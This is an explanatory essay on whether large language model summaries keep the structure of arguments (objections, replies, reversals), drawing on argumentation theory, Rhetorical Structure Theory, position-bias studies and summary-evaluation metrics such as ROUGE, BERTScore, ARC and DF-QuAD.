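# Whether AI Summaries Preserve the Structure of Arguments, and What Happens When People Rely on Them

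## What the structure of an argument is and how a summary can lose it

People use large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to summarise court judgments, scientific papers, parliamentary debates and public consultations, and some never read the source texts. Anyone who makes a decision from the summary alone relies on it to convey the argument in those texts. A judge needs to know what each party claimed and how the other side answered. A minister reading about a consultation needs to know who opposed the proposal and why. A summary can leave all of this out even if it gets every name, date and topic right.

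Whether AI summaries preserve arguments involves three separate questions: whether they leave out objections, whether they reverse positions (presenting an opponent as a supporter), and whether readers come away misled. Evidence on one does not settle the others. Neither of the first two faults necessarily misleads readers, who can often guess, for example, that a controversial proposal has opponents even when the summary mentions none.

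### The parts of an argument

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Argument and Argumentation* (2021) defines an argument as a structure in which some parts, the premises, support another part, the conclusion. That covers one side of a case. Most texts that people want summarised have at least two sides, as this very short one does:

> The city should close its centre to cars. Shopkeepers object that trade will fall. In a trial, however, takings recovered within a year.

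The opening sentence is a claim, a statement that the author wants the reader to accept. The shopkeepers' objection is a counterargument, a reason against the claim, and would be one even if the author had conceded it unprompted. The trial result is a reply, a reason against the counterargument. A statement supports another if it is a reason for it, and attacks it if it is a reason against it. An argument graph is a diagram of these relations, with statements as points and support or attack as arrows. The graph of the car ban argument has three points in a row and two attack arrows, one from the trial result to the objection and one from the objection to the claim.

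Nothing in the text supports the ban directly, as a sentence about cleaner air would. The trial result helps the ban only by weakening the shopkeepers' objection to it. Cunningham, Greene and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Driven Summarisation of Parliamentary Debates with Computational Argumentation*, classify such statements by following the arrows from the statement to the proposal and counting the attacks. The statement favours the proposal if the number is even and opposes it if the number is odd. The trial result is two attacks away, so it favours the ban. If a summary leaves out the shopkeepers' objection, the trial result no longer helps the ban, and a reader may wonder what the takings recovered from.

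Replying this way also concedes that takings fell, because otherwise they could not have recovered. *Argument Mining* (Lawrence and Reed, 2019), a survey of the field, distinguishes an attack on a conclusion from an attack on the step that leads to it, and the trial result can be used for either. Someone citing it may be disputing the shopkeepers' forecast, or may accept the forecast but deny that a fall lasting less than a year is reason enough to keep the cars.

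The philosopher Stephen Toulmin divided arguments more finely in his 1958 book *The Uses of Argument*, which rejected the idea that premises and conclusions are all an analyst needs. *The Toulmin Argument Model in Artificial Intelligence* (Verheij, 2009) explains his six parts using Toulmin's own example, a man called Harry. The claim is that Harry is a British subject, and the datum, or ground for it, is that he was born in Bermuda. The warrant, which licenses the step from datum to claim, is that people born in Bermuda are generally British subjects. The backing, which shows why the warrant holds, is the nationality statutes. The qualifier, "presumably", marks the strength of the step. The rebuttal, in Toulmin's usage, is an exceptional circumstance that would defeat the conclusion, for instance that both of Harry's parents were aliens.

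The reply in the car-ban text has the same parts, most of them unstated. Its datum is the recovery during the trial. Its conclusion is that a permanent closure would do the shops no lasting harm, and the warrant would be that permanent closures have the same effects as trial closures. A rebuttal might be that the city had waived the shops' local taxes during the trial. Lawrence and Reed point out that arguers often leave such steps unstated because they seem obvious, though sometimes they do it to hide a weakness. Anyone who shortens the text, human or machine, has to work out the missing steps before judging which of the stated ones can be cut.

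Researchers who test summaries usually use a coarser scheme than Toulmin's. They label each passage with an argument role, the job it does in the argument. *ARC* (Elaraby and Litman, 2025), which examines how much of a source's argument survives in a summary, uses three roles for Canadian legal cases: the issue before the court, the reasons for the decision, and the conclusion. For scientific articles, it uses a dataset that reduces Toulmin's six parts to three: the author's own claims, background claims, and data. Neither list has a separate role for counterarguments, so a test that relies on these roles can show that a summary left out reasons, but not whether those reasons were objections.

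### Argument mining and discourse analysis

Two research traditions supply the tools for comparing the structure of a source with that of its summary. One of them, argument mining, extracts arguments from text automatically. Lawrence and Reed describe a process in which the analyst divides the text into segments, sets aside those that aren't part of the argument, and links the rest to show which segments support or attack others.

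The instructions for human annotators in *Swiss4Arg* (2026), a collection of Swiss brochures in the country's national languages, assign each brochure one major claim. Every other claim supports or attacks the major claim, and every premise (a reason, fact or piece of evidence) supports or attacks one particular claim. Under these rules, the car ban is the major claim, the shopkeepers' claim that "trade will fall" attacks it, and the trial result is a premise that attacks the shopkeepers' claim. Each statement gets exactly one relation and one target, so the annotator cannot record that citing the trial result also partly concedes the objection.

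Language models can do much of this labelling. Pietroń, Tomski and colleagues (2026), in *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification*, asked several models whether a passage was for or against a thesis. The best, GPT-5.2, was right 91.9% of the time on a collection that offered only those two answers, and 78.0% of the time on one that added "no argument". All the models had trouble with implicit criticism, which matters for summaries because a polite speaker in a committee or courtroom may never state an objection outright.

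Counting the links a summary preserves can also hide the loss of every objection. Lawrence and Reed describe a widely used collection of 402 persuasive essays in which annotators marked 3,613 support relations and only 219 attacks. Summaries that kept every support relation and no attacks would preserve 94% of the links.

Discourse analysis has a wider scope. *Sentiment Analysis of German Twitter* (2019) uses the term for splitting a text into elementary units, typically single propositions, and working out the relations that make them cohere. Some relations join parts of equal weight, while in others one part matters more to the text as a whole and the other depends on it. In the car-ban text, "however" marks a contrast between the trial result and the sentence before it. A discourse analyst would also link a sentence about the date of the trial to the rest of the text, but an argument miner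 would probably discard that sentence.

The two descriptions partly overlap. *End-to-End Argument Mining over Varying Rhetorical Structures* (2024) reviews earlier work that found that about 60% of the links in an argument graph match links in a discourse analysis of the same text. Discourse relations such as reason, cause and evidence tended to match support. So knowing how the parts of a text depend on one another helps in finding its argument, but it doesn't account for many of the argument's links.

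### Four failures

The car-ban text is short enough to show, side by side, how a summary can go wrong.

| Failure | Summary | What a reader may conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving out the objection | The city should close its centre to cars. In a trial, takings recovered within a year. | Nobody opposes the ban. |
| Leaving out the reply | The city should close its centre to cars. Shopkeepers object that trade will fall. | The author has no answer to the shopkeepers. |
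| Reversing who holds what | Shopkeepers want the city to close its centre to cars, because takings recovered within a year in a trial. | The people with most to lose are in favour. |
| Stripping a qualification | The city should close its centre to cars. Shopkeepers object that trade will fall, but in a trial takings recovered. | Any loss of trade was too brief to matter. |

The missing objection and the missing reply are both omissions of important content, but they have opposite effects on the reader. Leaving out the objection makes the ban look uncontroversial, while leaving out only the reply makes it look worse than it does in the author's full argument.

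Cunningham and colleagues found a case of lost opposition in a European Parliament debate about the internal market and globalisation. They scored the strength of each provision from 0 to 1, with 0.5 as an even balance. A provision calling for the EU's "Better Regulation" programme to continue scored 0.47 in the debate itself, slightly more opposed than supported. In a summary by Claude Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, it scored 0.89. That summary kept three supporting statements, one of which reported an apparent consensus, and only one objection. A summary by the larger Claude Sonnet kept six objections, and the provision scored 0.54. These scores are rough, because Haiku also drew the arrows linking the statements, and in a separate test it matched human labels on only about two-thirds of pairs. Several of the listed objections are also about globalisation in general and have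 little to do with the regulation programme. But even without the scores, the sentences clearly show that Haiku's summary weakened the opposition.

Reversing who holds which position is misrepresentation, in which a summary includes content from the source but states it wrongly or credits it to the wrong person. The reversal in the table is the most serious form, inversion, which turns support into opposition or opposition into support. It resembles the straw man, the fallacy of answering a position that the opponent does not hold. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one explanation of why fallacies work is that their real target is often a third party who does not know the details of the exchange. The shopkeepers would spot the error at once, but someone who has only the summary is in the position of that third party, even if no one meant to deceive them.

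The missing qualification could be classed as either an omission or a misstatement. If "within a year" counts as a separate fact, the summary has omitted it. If it counts as part of the statement about takings, the summary has misstated that fact. The choice affects any tally of errors. Elaraby and Litman broke each passage into small facts, counted missing facts separately from misstated ones, and found far more missing. Under either label, the summary lacks the words that mattered to a shopkeeper with three months' savings.

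### Why true sentences are not enough

Only the reversed summary in the table contains a sentence that the source doesn't support. The author did call for the ban, the shopkeepers did object, and takings did recover in the trial. The other three summaries mislead because of what readers infer from the sentences that remain.

In a deductive argument, where true premises guarantee the conclusion, adding a premise never makes the argument invalid. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this property monotonicity, and describes a growing view among researchers that everyday reasoning mostly lacks it. For example, we can reasonably conclude that Harry is presumably British from his birthplace in Bermuda and the general rule about Bermudans. If we add that both his parents were aliens, the conclusion no longer follows, even though the birthplace and the rule are still true. A summary of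 Harry's file that left out his parents' status would lead a careful reader to the wrong answer without containing a false sentence.

Checks that work one sentence at a time are therefore poorly suited to detecting lost objections. Cunningham and colleagues automatically tested whether the source backs each sentence of a summary. For one of their two debates, Haiku's summary scored higher on this test than Sonnet's, 0.69 to 0.60, although it preserved the balance for and against the provisions less well.

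### What counts as success

No summary can keep everything. The legal cases that Elaraby and Litman use average 4,382 words, and the summaries that human experts wrote for them average 273, about a sixteenth of the length. Coverage, the share of the source's important content that appears in the summary, therefore depends on choosing well what to include. Passages with an argument role make up under 8% of the cases' text but two-thirds of the experts' summaries, so the experts evidently gave priority to the argument.

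Structural fidelity is how far a summary keeps the source's claims, reasons and counterarguments, and the relations between them. A fair test is whether someone who reads only the summary would form the same view as a reader of the source about what the author claims, what is in dispute, and on what grounds. A faithful summary of a bad argument lets the reader see that it is bad, but need not lead them to the right view about car bans. The standard also depends on length. "The author wants a car-free centre; shopkeepers fear for their trade" is a decent summary if the limit is eleven words, but a poor one if the limit is fifty, because there would be room to mention the trial.

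A longer summary can also be less faithful than a shorter one. Cunningham and colleagues construct a debate with six arguments about two proposals, and two summaries of it. The longer summary keeps four arguments but drops everything said against the first proposal, which makes it look unopposed even though three-quarters of the arguments about it were against it. The shorter summary keeps three arguments and leaves both proposals about as strong as they were in the debate, so Cunningham and colleagues judge it much more faithful. By their own figures, though, it drops the only argument for the first proposal. A reader would correctly learn that the proposal fared badly, but the summary fails to preserve the grounds for supporting it.

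Readers of the source also disagree among themselves, which complicates the comparison with a summary. Cunningham and colleagues asked experts in EU politics to label pairs of statements from parliamentary debates as attack, support or neither, and the experts' labels matched for 76.6% of pairs. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best of the models they tried, agreed with the final human labels 74% of the time. When experts differ over whether a speaker was objecting at all, a summary can fairly take either reading. A summary is harder to defend when it misses something every reader of the source would have noticed, such as the shopkeepers.

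## Why shortening a text can remove or reverse an objection

Shortening a text means ranking its parts, and authors usually treat an objection as less important than the claim it opposes. One theory of how the parts of a text connect makes that ranking explicit, and so predicts which objections a summary will lose first. A second theory, from research on automated reasoning, shows how the loss affects the argument. In the car-ban text, removing a single sentence can turn a successful defence of the ban into a failed one.

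### Nuclei and satellites

*Rhetorical Structure Theory* (Mann and Thompson, 1988) describes a text by the relations between its parts. The theory (RST) came out of a project to make computers write, whose members could find no account of text structure detailed enough to program from. In most RST relations, one part (the nucleus) makes the main point and the other (the satellite) helps the reader understand or accept it. For example, a claim is a nucleus and the evidence for it is a satellite. Pairs of parts combine into larger parts, which combine in turn until one tree covers the whole text.

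An objection can appear in the tree as part of a concession, an antithesis or a contrast. The RST site's *Introduction to RST* defines a concession as a relation in which the author affirms both parts, although they seem inconsistent, and the conceded part is the satellite, as in "Although the shops will lose some trade, the city should close its centre to cars." In an antithesis, the satellite holds ideas that the author disfavours, as in "Shopkeepers expect ruin, but the ban will bring them customers." A contrast has two nuclei and no satellite, because neither half is more central to the author's purpose, as in "Cyclists want the centre closed to cars, while shopkeepers want it open."

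Rank follows the author's purpose, so an advocate's text tends to put the other side's reasons in satellites, while a neutral report can give both sides equal rank. Grammar alone doesn't settle which relation applies. "But" joins grammatically equal clauses, yet in the RST site's analysis of a short text about Darwin's work as a geologist, the remark before "but", that people now see him as a biologist, is a concession.

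### Summarising by nuclei

Researchers had long suspected that the nuclei of a text's tree would make a good summary of it. Marcu (1997), in *The Rhetorical Parsing, Summarization, and Generation of Natural Language Texts*, turned the idea into a procedure:

1. Divide the text into units of about a clause and build the tree, using words such as "although" and "but" as clues to the relations.
2. Work upwards from the single units, each of which represents itself. A larger part takes over the representatives of its nucleus, or of both nuclei if it has two. Marcu calls these representatives the promotion set.
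3. Score each unit by the highest point it reaches. In a tree with *d* levels, a unit that represents the whole text scores *d*, a unit that gets no further than the level below scores *d* − 1, and so on down to 1.
4. Keep the units with the highest scores until the summary is long enough.

The sentence "Although shopkeepers fear for their trade, the city should close its centre to cars" has a tree with two levels. The recommendation is the nucleus, so it rises to the top and scores 2, while the shopkeepers' fear stays at the bottom and scores 1. If there is room for only one clause, the summary is "The city should close its centre to cars." The method drops the objection by design, because an author who puts an objection after "although" marks it as the less important part.

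The same loss occurs in the full car-ban text. An analyst could plausibly pair the objection with the trial result, make the trial result the nucleus because the author favours it, and attach the pair to the claim as a satellite. The claim then scores 3, the trial result 2 and the objection 1. The first cut removes the objection and makes the ban look unopposed. Another analyst might read the objection and the trial result as a neutral contrast. Both would then score 2, and the scores would give no basis for dropping one before the other.

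A summary can drop both sides of a contrast even when they rank equally. Marcu's worked example, a *Scientific American* passage on the weather of Mars, contains both a concession and a contrast. One sentence concedes that "the atmosphere holds a small amount of water" before stating that most Martian weather consists of dust or carbon dioxide. The concession scores 3 and the main clause 5. Elsewhere the passage says that the tropical midday sun can thaw ice, but that the water evaporates almost at once. These two contrasting facts also score only 3 each, because the whole contrast sits deep inside a satellite. A summary of the four highest-scoring units omits the concession and both of these facts.

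In *From discourse structures to text summaries*, Marcu tested whether readers rank clauses the same way by asking 13 computer science graduate students to rate the importance of every clause in that passage and four others. Nine thought the clause about atmospheric water belonged in no summary, while 11 rated its main clause very important. Across the five texts, selecting clauses with trees drawn by two trained analysts found 56% of those that most students considered very important, and 66% of the selected clauses were in that group. Random selection scored about 26% on both measures.

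So nuclei predict some, but not all, of what readers want kept. In the passage on smart cards, a clause about how much data the cards hold and another about how robustly they hold it have equal rank in the tree, but Marcu found that most of the students thought only the first was important. These two clauses don't oppose each other, but the result suggests that readers can value one clause over another that the theory treats as its equal.

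### When an omission changes the verdict

RST ranks sentences but has no rule for deciding who wins an argument. *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning* (Dung, 1995) provides one that depends only on which arguments attack which, not on their content. An argument is acceptable relative to a set of arguments if, whenever an argument attacks it, a member of the set attacks that attacker. A set is admissible if none of its members attack each other and every member is acceptable relative to the set.

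A cautious reasoner can build such a set in rounds, first accepting every argument that nothing attacks. In each later round, the reasoner adds every argument that the accepted ones defend, stopping when there is nothing new to add. Dung calls the result the grounded extension.

In the car-ban text, the trial result is accepted first because nothing attacks it. The claim is accepted next because the trial result attacks the objection to it. The objection is not accepted because nothing defends it against the trial result.

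If a summary omits the trial result, nothing attacks the objection, so the objection is accepted in the first round and the claim, now undefended, is rejected. Leaving out one true sentence has reversed the outcome of the author's argument. If the summary omits the objection too, nothing attacks the claim, so it is accepted again, with no sign that anyone disputed it.

| What the summary keeps | What a cautious reasoner accepts | The claim |
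|---|---|---|
| Claim, objection, reply | Reply and claim | Stands, after a dispute |
| Claim, objection | Objection | Falls |
| Claim | Claim | Stands, apparently undisputed |
| Claim, reply | Claim and reply | Stands, with a reply to nothing |

Checking only the verdict is therefore a poor way to test a summary. The verdict is right in three of the four rows, but in two of those three the summary leaves out the dispute.

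A summary can just as easily reverse the outcome of a longer exchange. Suppose the shopkeepers answered that the trial took place in a boom year, and the author had no reply. That answer would defeat the trial result, so the shopkeepers' objection would stand and the author's claim would fail. A summary that stopped at the trial result would make the case for the ban appear to succeed. In any single chain of attacks, removing the last one reverses the verdict on the first claim.

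When arguments attack each other, omitting the final reply produces a stalemate. In Dung's example, two people from warring countries argue about whose government is blocking negotiations. The first complains that the other's government refuses to recognise theirs. The second replies that the refusal is mutual, which leaves neither ahead. The first then calls the other government terrorist, which would justify refusing to recognise it. This reply wins the dispute for the first speaker, but without it a cautious reasoner accepts neither side's argument.

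Omissions often matter less in real debates than in these examples. If the author had given two good replies to the shopkeepers, a summary could leave out either one without changing the result. The theory also doesn't distinguish weak objections from strong ones, so either kind defeats a claim if nobody answers it. Methods that grade the strength of arguments are meant to fix this. And a human reader may dismiss an objection even if it goes unanswered.

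Marcu's method and Dung's theory fit together in an awkward way, because the phrasing of an exchange decides which part of it disappears. Here is the same argument in a different wording:

> The city should close its centre to cars. Shopkeepers object that trade will fall, although in a trial takings recovered within a year.

This version keeps all three statements and both attacks, but it puts the trial result in an "although" clause. That makes the result a satellite of the objection, so shortening the text removes it first. Without this reply, the objection stands unanswered and the outcome is reversed. Shortening the original wording removes the objection instead, which hides the dispute. An advocate of the ban would be unlikely to write this version, but a reporter might.

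### Possible causes in language models

Marcu's program copies clauses from the source unchanged, whereas a language model writes new sentences and doesn't need to be given a discourse tree. If the model's summaries lose objections, the cause must be how it processes the source or what it learned to include during training. Researchers have evidence for some possible causes, but none that links them specifically to lost objections.

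One possible cause is position bias, the tendency to use some parts of a long input more than others. Many models use material at the beginning and end best. In an essay that opens with its claim and closes with its conclusion, the objections and replies fall in between, so a summary affected by this bias would tend to keep the claim and omit them.

Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Lost in the Middle*, offer an explanation for the bias. They trained small models from scratch to recall lists of 64 items. Models that had to recall the whole list tended to start from its beginning, while those that had to recall only the last few items favoured the end. GPT-2 models trained on both tasks at once did worst in the middle. The preference for the beginning depended on reading from left to right. It disappeared when the researchers disrupted "attention sinks", the first few words of an input,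 which receive much of a model's attention whatever they mean. These were small models learning lists, so the findings may not apply to a frontier model reading a court judgment.

The bias also changes with the length of the input. According to *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits* (2025), models handle information in the middle less well until the input fills about half of what they can take in at once. Beyond that, the advantage for information at the beginning fades, and models do best with information nearest the end.

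The newest models may have too little position bias for it to explain anything. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, gave models 20 documents and a question that only one of them answered, and varied where that document appeared. In English, its position changed the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 by at most 2.1 percentage points. In earlier research, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell by more than 20 points when the document was in the middle. Position had even less effect on models that reason at length before answering. But the models in this test had a question to guide their search, whereas a model writing a summary has to select what is important without one.

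Results on summaries are less reassuring, though they come from older models. *Unstructured Evidence Attribution for Long Context Query Focused Summarization* (2025) examined the passages that models cited as evidence for their summaries of long documents. Every model tested without extra training neglected the middle of the documents, while the reference summaries drew evenly on the source in all but one collection.

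Ma (2025), in *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization*, asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash for neutral overviews of three news articles on abortion, one supporting abortion rights, one opposing them and one neutral. The overviews were slightly closer in meaning to whichever article came first. The order had no reliable effect on how many words the overview shared with each article, or on how well the articles supported it. A small lean towards the first article is a weaker effect than leaving out an objection.

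Another possible cause is what the model has learned to treat as important. *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (2025) asked 13 models for summaries of between 10 and 200 words, assuming that a tighter limit removes the least important content first. It then checked which questions about the source each summary still answered. The results for discussion sections of astrophysics papers are relevant to concessions, because a limitation that authors admit is a counterargument to their own findings. On a scale from 1 to 5, the models' summaries scored 3.5 for the main findings and 1.1 for the limitations. Astrophysicists rated the importance of the same two topics at 4.8 and 2.3.

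The comparison is rough, because the summaries' scores measure how much content they included, while the experts' scores are opinions. Limitations scored well below findings in both, by similar margins. But when asked directly, the models rated the limitations fairly important, at 3.6, even though their summaries left them out almost entirely. Users will therefore learn little about whether a model's summaries contain objections by asking the model whether it values them. The newest model tested dates from August 2024, so current models may behave differently.

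Training on human preferences may also contribute, because developers adjust models towards answers that people rate highly. If raters like summaries that read smoothly and reach a clear point, the training would reward leaving out objections. This is conjecture, and training could have the opposite effect if raters who know the source well mark down one-sided summaries.

### Human summarisers drop concessions too

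People also leave out concessions when they summarize, so it may seem unfair to blame models for doing it. Nine of Marcu's 13 students would have dropped the clause about atmospheric water. One of the astrophysicists wrote that limitations are "not necessary for a summary". *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) found that human summaries are shorter relative to the source than model summaries, so people have less space for concessions.

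Leaving out details is often sensible. Readers who never learn that Mars has a few water-ice clouds will still have the right idea of its weather. Dropping the shopkeepers' objection matters more, because a reader deciding about the ban needs to know that it has opponents. How much an omission matters depends on the missing sentence's role in the argument, no matter who left it out.

People also disagree about what to leave out. Four of the 13 students rated the clause about water very important, and the astrophysicists' ratings hardly agreed. The models in *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* were far more consistent, both across repeated attempts and across companies. Someone who reads summaries by several people therefore has a fair chance of finding the objection in one of them, while summaries from several models may all omit it.

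A short summary can still keep both the objection and the reply. "Shopkeepers' fears of lost trade proved short-lived" does so in seven words by merging statements instead of choosing between them. Human writers seem more willing than models to rework a source in this way, since *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* found that models stick more closely to the order of the original. Models can certainly write such a sentence, so brevity does not force them to leave it out.

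### A missing experiment

The proposed causes would produce different patterns of omission. If summaries drop objections because of their position, moving an objection to the start of the text should keep it in the summary. If models have learned to treat objections as unimportant, the objection should be dropped wherever it appears. If models rank clauses roughly as Marcu's method does, an objection introduced by "although" should be dropped more often than the same objection in a contrast between two equal clauses.

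Nobody appears to have published a direct test of that last prediction. A simple test would be to write each objection both ways, keep everything else the same, and count how many of each kind survive in the summaries. The closest studies merge the two cases. Mithun and Kosseim (2017), in *Measuring the Effect of Discourse Relations on Blog Summarization*, found that using comparison relations improved the content of summaries of blogs and news, but they treated comparison as a single class. *Incorporating Distributions of Discourse Structure for Long Document Abstractive Summarization* (2023) also groups contrast with concession, so its results can't show whether an objection's rank affects its survival. Without a direct test, the claim that language models drop subordinate objections first rests on an analogy with a program from 1997.

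## How fidelity to an argument is measured

Reading the source is the surest way to check whether a summary has kept its argument, but doing so makes the summary unnecessary, so researchers have developed automatic measures. Some compare the wording or meaning of the summary and the source, while others check for particular speakers, facts or relations between statements. The measures differ considerably in which of the car-ban failures they can detect.

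### Word overlap and similarity of meaning

ROUGE, one of the oldest measures still in wide use, counts the words or short runs of words that a summary shares with another text, which may be the source or a summary written by a person. ROUGE-1 counts single words and ROUGE-2 counts pairs of adjacent words. BERTScore is meant to compare meanings instead. A language model converts each word, in its context, into a list of numbers, and words used in similar senses get similar numbers. Each word is then paired with its closest match in the other text. Precision is the average similarity between the summary's words and their matches in the source, and recall is the same average taken over the source's words. The usual score combines the two.

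Neither measure accounts for who said what. Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025) demonstrate this in *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* with an invented debate about office spending. John strongly supports spending more money on doughnuts, Paul calls the proposal a waste of money, and Ringo would rather buy pastries. The table gives the scores for four summaries of this debate. The last column uses the paper's own method, which scores each speaker separately.

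| Summary | ROUGE-2 | BERTScore | BERTScore by speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| John's and Paul's opinions swapped | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| Ringo left out | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.51 |
| Legitimate paraphrase | 0.07 | 0.62 | 0.56 |

On both standard measures, the summary that swaps John's and Paul's opinions scores higher than the legitimate paraphrase, because it keeps almost every word of the debate while the paraphrase replaces most of them. The same would happen with the car-ban text, because a summary that wrongly says the shopkeepers want the cars gone can take nearly all its words from the source. This mattered less for programs like Marcu's, but language models are supposed to paraphrase, and these measures lower their scores when they do.

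### Reconstructing each speaker's position

As a remedy, Cunningham, Cross and Greene propose having a second language model read only the summary and write down what it conveys about each speaker: the issue raised, the position taken, the arguments and any proposals. BERTScore then compares each reconstruction with the speaker's actual speech, and the average over all speakers is the summary's score. If the summary attributes Paul's opinion to John, the reconstruction of John's position will match his speech poorly. If the summary omits Ringo, there is nothing to reconstruct and his score is zero.

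This puts the doughnut summaries in the right order, but the reversal scores 0.50, only 0.06 below the paraphrase at 0.56. The faithful summary scores 0.21 above the paraphrase because BERTScore is still used for the final comparison, and it gives higher scores to the speaker's own words. A score of 0.53 in a real debate could therefore mean either that the summary reversed someone's position or that it reported the position accurately in different words. Reversals are probably harder to detect in real speeches, because John's whole speech is one sentence about what he supports, while a five-minute speech contains a lot of other material that would still match after a reversal.

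Reporting precision and recall separately helps distinguish omission from misrepresentation. Low recall means that much of what a speaker said is missing, and low precision means that the summary attributes things to the speaker that the speech doesn't support. A speaker left out of the summary gets a recall of 0 and a precision of 1, because the summary attributes nothing false to them. This is reasonable, but it means that a summary can get high average precision by leaving out most speakers.

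Two checks support the reconstruction step. Four models reconstructed the content of 147 speeches from seven summaries, and the scores from every pair of models had a correlation of at least 0.74, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. Three experts also examined the reconstructions for 30 speakers and judged 96% of them accurate. So the second model does find what a summary contains about each speaker. Neither check compares the final scores with people's opinions of how fairly the summary treated the speakers. The main evidence that the scores reflect fairness is the doughnut example.

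### Counting facts by argument role

ARC, short for Argument Representation Coverage, scores a summary by argument role, not by speaker. Elaraby and Litman compute it in four steps:

1. Take the passages that human annotators have labelled with an argument role and considered important enough for a summary.
2. Ask a language model to split each passage into atomic facts, the smallest statements that still make sense alone.
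3. Discard any statement that doesn't follow from the passage. In one case a father wanted the mother cited for contempt because she had denied him access to their child. GPT-4o, the model that did the splitting, produced the "fact" that the father had applied for denial of access, and this check removed it.
4. Ask an LLM judge, a language model that scores another model's output, whether the summary covers each remaining fact correctly, omits it or gets it wrong.

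A fact counts as 1 if the summary covers it correctly and 0 otherwise. Two averages then give the scores:

> role score = facts covered correctly ÷ all facts in the passage
>
> summary score = sum of the role scores ÷ number of passages

Because the second average runs over passages, a passage with one fact matters as much as a passage with six. The four faulty summaries of the car-ban text show how this works. Suppose that annotators marked all three sentences as important, and that the trial result splits into two facts, that takings recovered and that this took no more than a year. A careful judge would then give roughly these scores:

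| Failure | Claim | Objection | Reply | Summary score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving out the objection | 1 | 0 (missing) | 1 | 0.67 |
| Leaving out the reply | 1 | 1 | 0 (missing) | 0.67 |
| Reversing who holds what | 1 | 0 (wrong) | 1 | 0.67 |
| Stripping a qualification | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.83 |

Three different failures get the same total. The details behind the total are more useful because they show which passage was affected and whether the objection was missing or reversed. But ARC counts content and does not check how it is connected. A summary could state all four facts without indicating that the trial result answers the shopkeepers' objection, and still score a perfect 1.

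It can also be hard to tell a missing fact from a wrong one. In two examples that Elaraby and Litman publish, summaries of computer graphics papers dropped a comparison with earlier work. One summary left out that an older method lacked a certain property, and the judge labeled the fact wrong. The other left out that a new technique needed slightly more computing resources than an older one, and the judge labeled the fact missing. It was similarly unclear which label fit "within a year" in the car-ban text.

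To find out whether models favour some roles over others, Elaraby and Litman define a bias score for each role:

> bias = (1 − role score) ÷ log(1 + the role's share of all arguments in the source)

The score is 0 if the summary covers the role completely, and it rises as coverage falls. The logarithm adjusts for how common the role is, but the adjustment is strong. If a summary covers two roles equally well, at 0.6, but one makes up half of the source's arguments and the other a tenth, the rarer role's bias score is more than four times as high, which a reader might mistake for unequal treatment. Elaraby and Litman therefore also report the plain shortfall, 1 minus the role score, and find that the adjustment partly explains why one role in the scientific papers had seemed so neglected.

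ARC measures only recall, so irrelevant extra material doesn't lower a summary's score. Elaraby and Litman also calculated precision, the share of a summary's facts that were important, for 100 legal summaries. The two measures ranked the eight models in broadly similar orders, with a rank correlation of 0.50.

### What ARC's validation shows

Elaraby and Litman tested ARC against 90 summaries of legal opinions that two legal experts had rated from 1 (no arguments covered) to 4 (all covered). The experts agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.46 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Dropping the three summaries on which they differed by more than one point raised kappa to 0.605. On the remaining 87, ARC's scores correlated with the experts' average rating at 0.593, compared with 0.539 for ROUGE-1, which only counts shared words, and 0.517 for BERTScore.

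A gap of 0.054 is too small to prove much with 87 summaries. By a standard calculation, the true correlation could plausibly be between about 0.44 and 0.71 for ARC, and between 0.37 and 0.67 for ROUGE-1. Elaraby and Litman show that each measure does better than chance, but not that one beats the other. The choice of judge affected the result more than the choice between ARC and ROUGE. ARC's correlation was 0.593 with GPT-4o, 0.638 with a version of DeepSeek-R1, and 0.480 with the smallest Qwen model they tried, which is below ROUGE-1's.

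Elaraby and Litman compared each summary with the passages that annotators had already picked out as important, so ROUGE-1 benefited from the same human selection as ARC. The small gap between the two suggests that this selection accounts for much of ARC's performance, and that splitting the passages into facts adds less. Counting words probably also works well here because most of the errors in these summaries were omissions, and a summary that leaves out an argument usually leaves out its words too. The doughnut example suggests that ROUGE would do much worse on summaries that reversed positions.

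The experts rated coverage, not whether the summary kept the links between arguments, so even a perfect correlation with their ratings would be little evidence of how well ARC measures structural fidelity. The better argument for ARC is its detail. Knowing that a summary lost two of the court's reasons is much more useful to a lawyer than a ROUGE score of 0.4.

### Comparing argument graphs

Relations are the subject of the study that supplied the Better Regulation example. Cunningham and colleagues draw one argument graph for a debate and another for its summary. Each provision of the proposal under debate is a point, and so is each argument from the speeches. A language model draws the arrows by labelling pairs of statements. Five measures (properties, in an earlier version of the paper) then describe the graphs:

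| Measure | What it calculates |
|---|---|
| Argument relevance | The share of arguments that connect, directly or through other arguments, to at least one provision |
| Pro-con ratio | The number of arguments for a provision, divided by the number for or against it |
| D-preferability-consistency | The share of provisions that are acceptable in both graphs or in neither |
| Balance-consistency | The share of provisions whose strength is on the same side of 0.5 in both graphs |
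| ε-accuracy | The share of provisions whose strength in the summary is within a chosen margin, such as 0.1, of their strength in the debate |

The definition of "acceptable" here builds on Dung's theory. A provision is acceptable if it belongs to at least one of the largest sets of arguments that don't attack each other and can answer every attack from outside the set. In the trial on real debates, this measure was high only because no provision met that condition, so the graphs agreed by default. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that graded strengths may be more informative.

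Those strengths come from a formula called DF-QuAD. Rago, Toni and colleagues, in *Discontinuity-free decision support with quantitative argumentation debates*, developed it to help people make decisions about complex problems. Every statement starts with a base score, *b*, between 0 and 1. The formula first combines the strengths of a statement's supporters into a single number, *S*:

> *S* = 1 − (1 − *s*₁)(1 − *s*₂)…(1 − *s*ₙ)

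It combines the attackers into *A* in the same way, and then moves the base score up or down:

> if *S* is larger than *A*: strength = *b* + (1 − *b*)(*S* − *A*)
>
> otherwise: strength = *b* − *b*(*A* − *S*)

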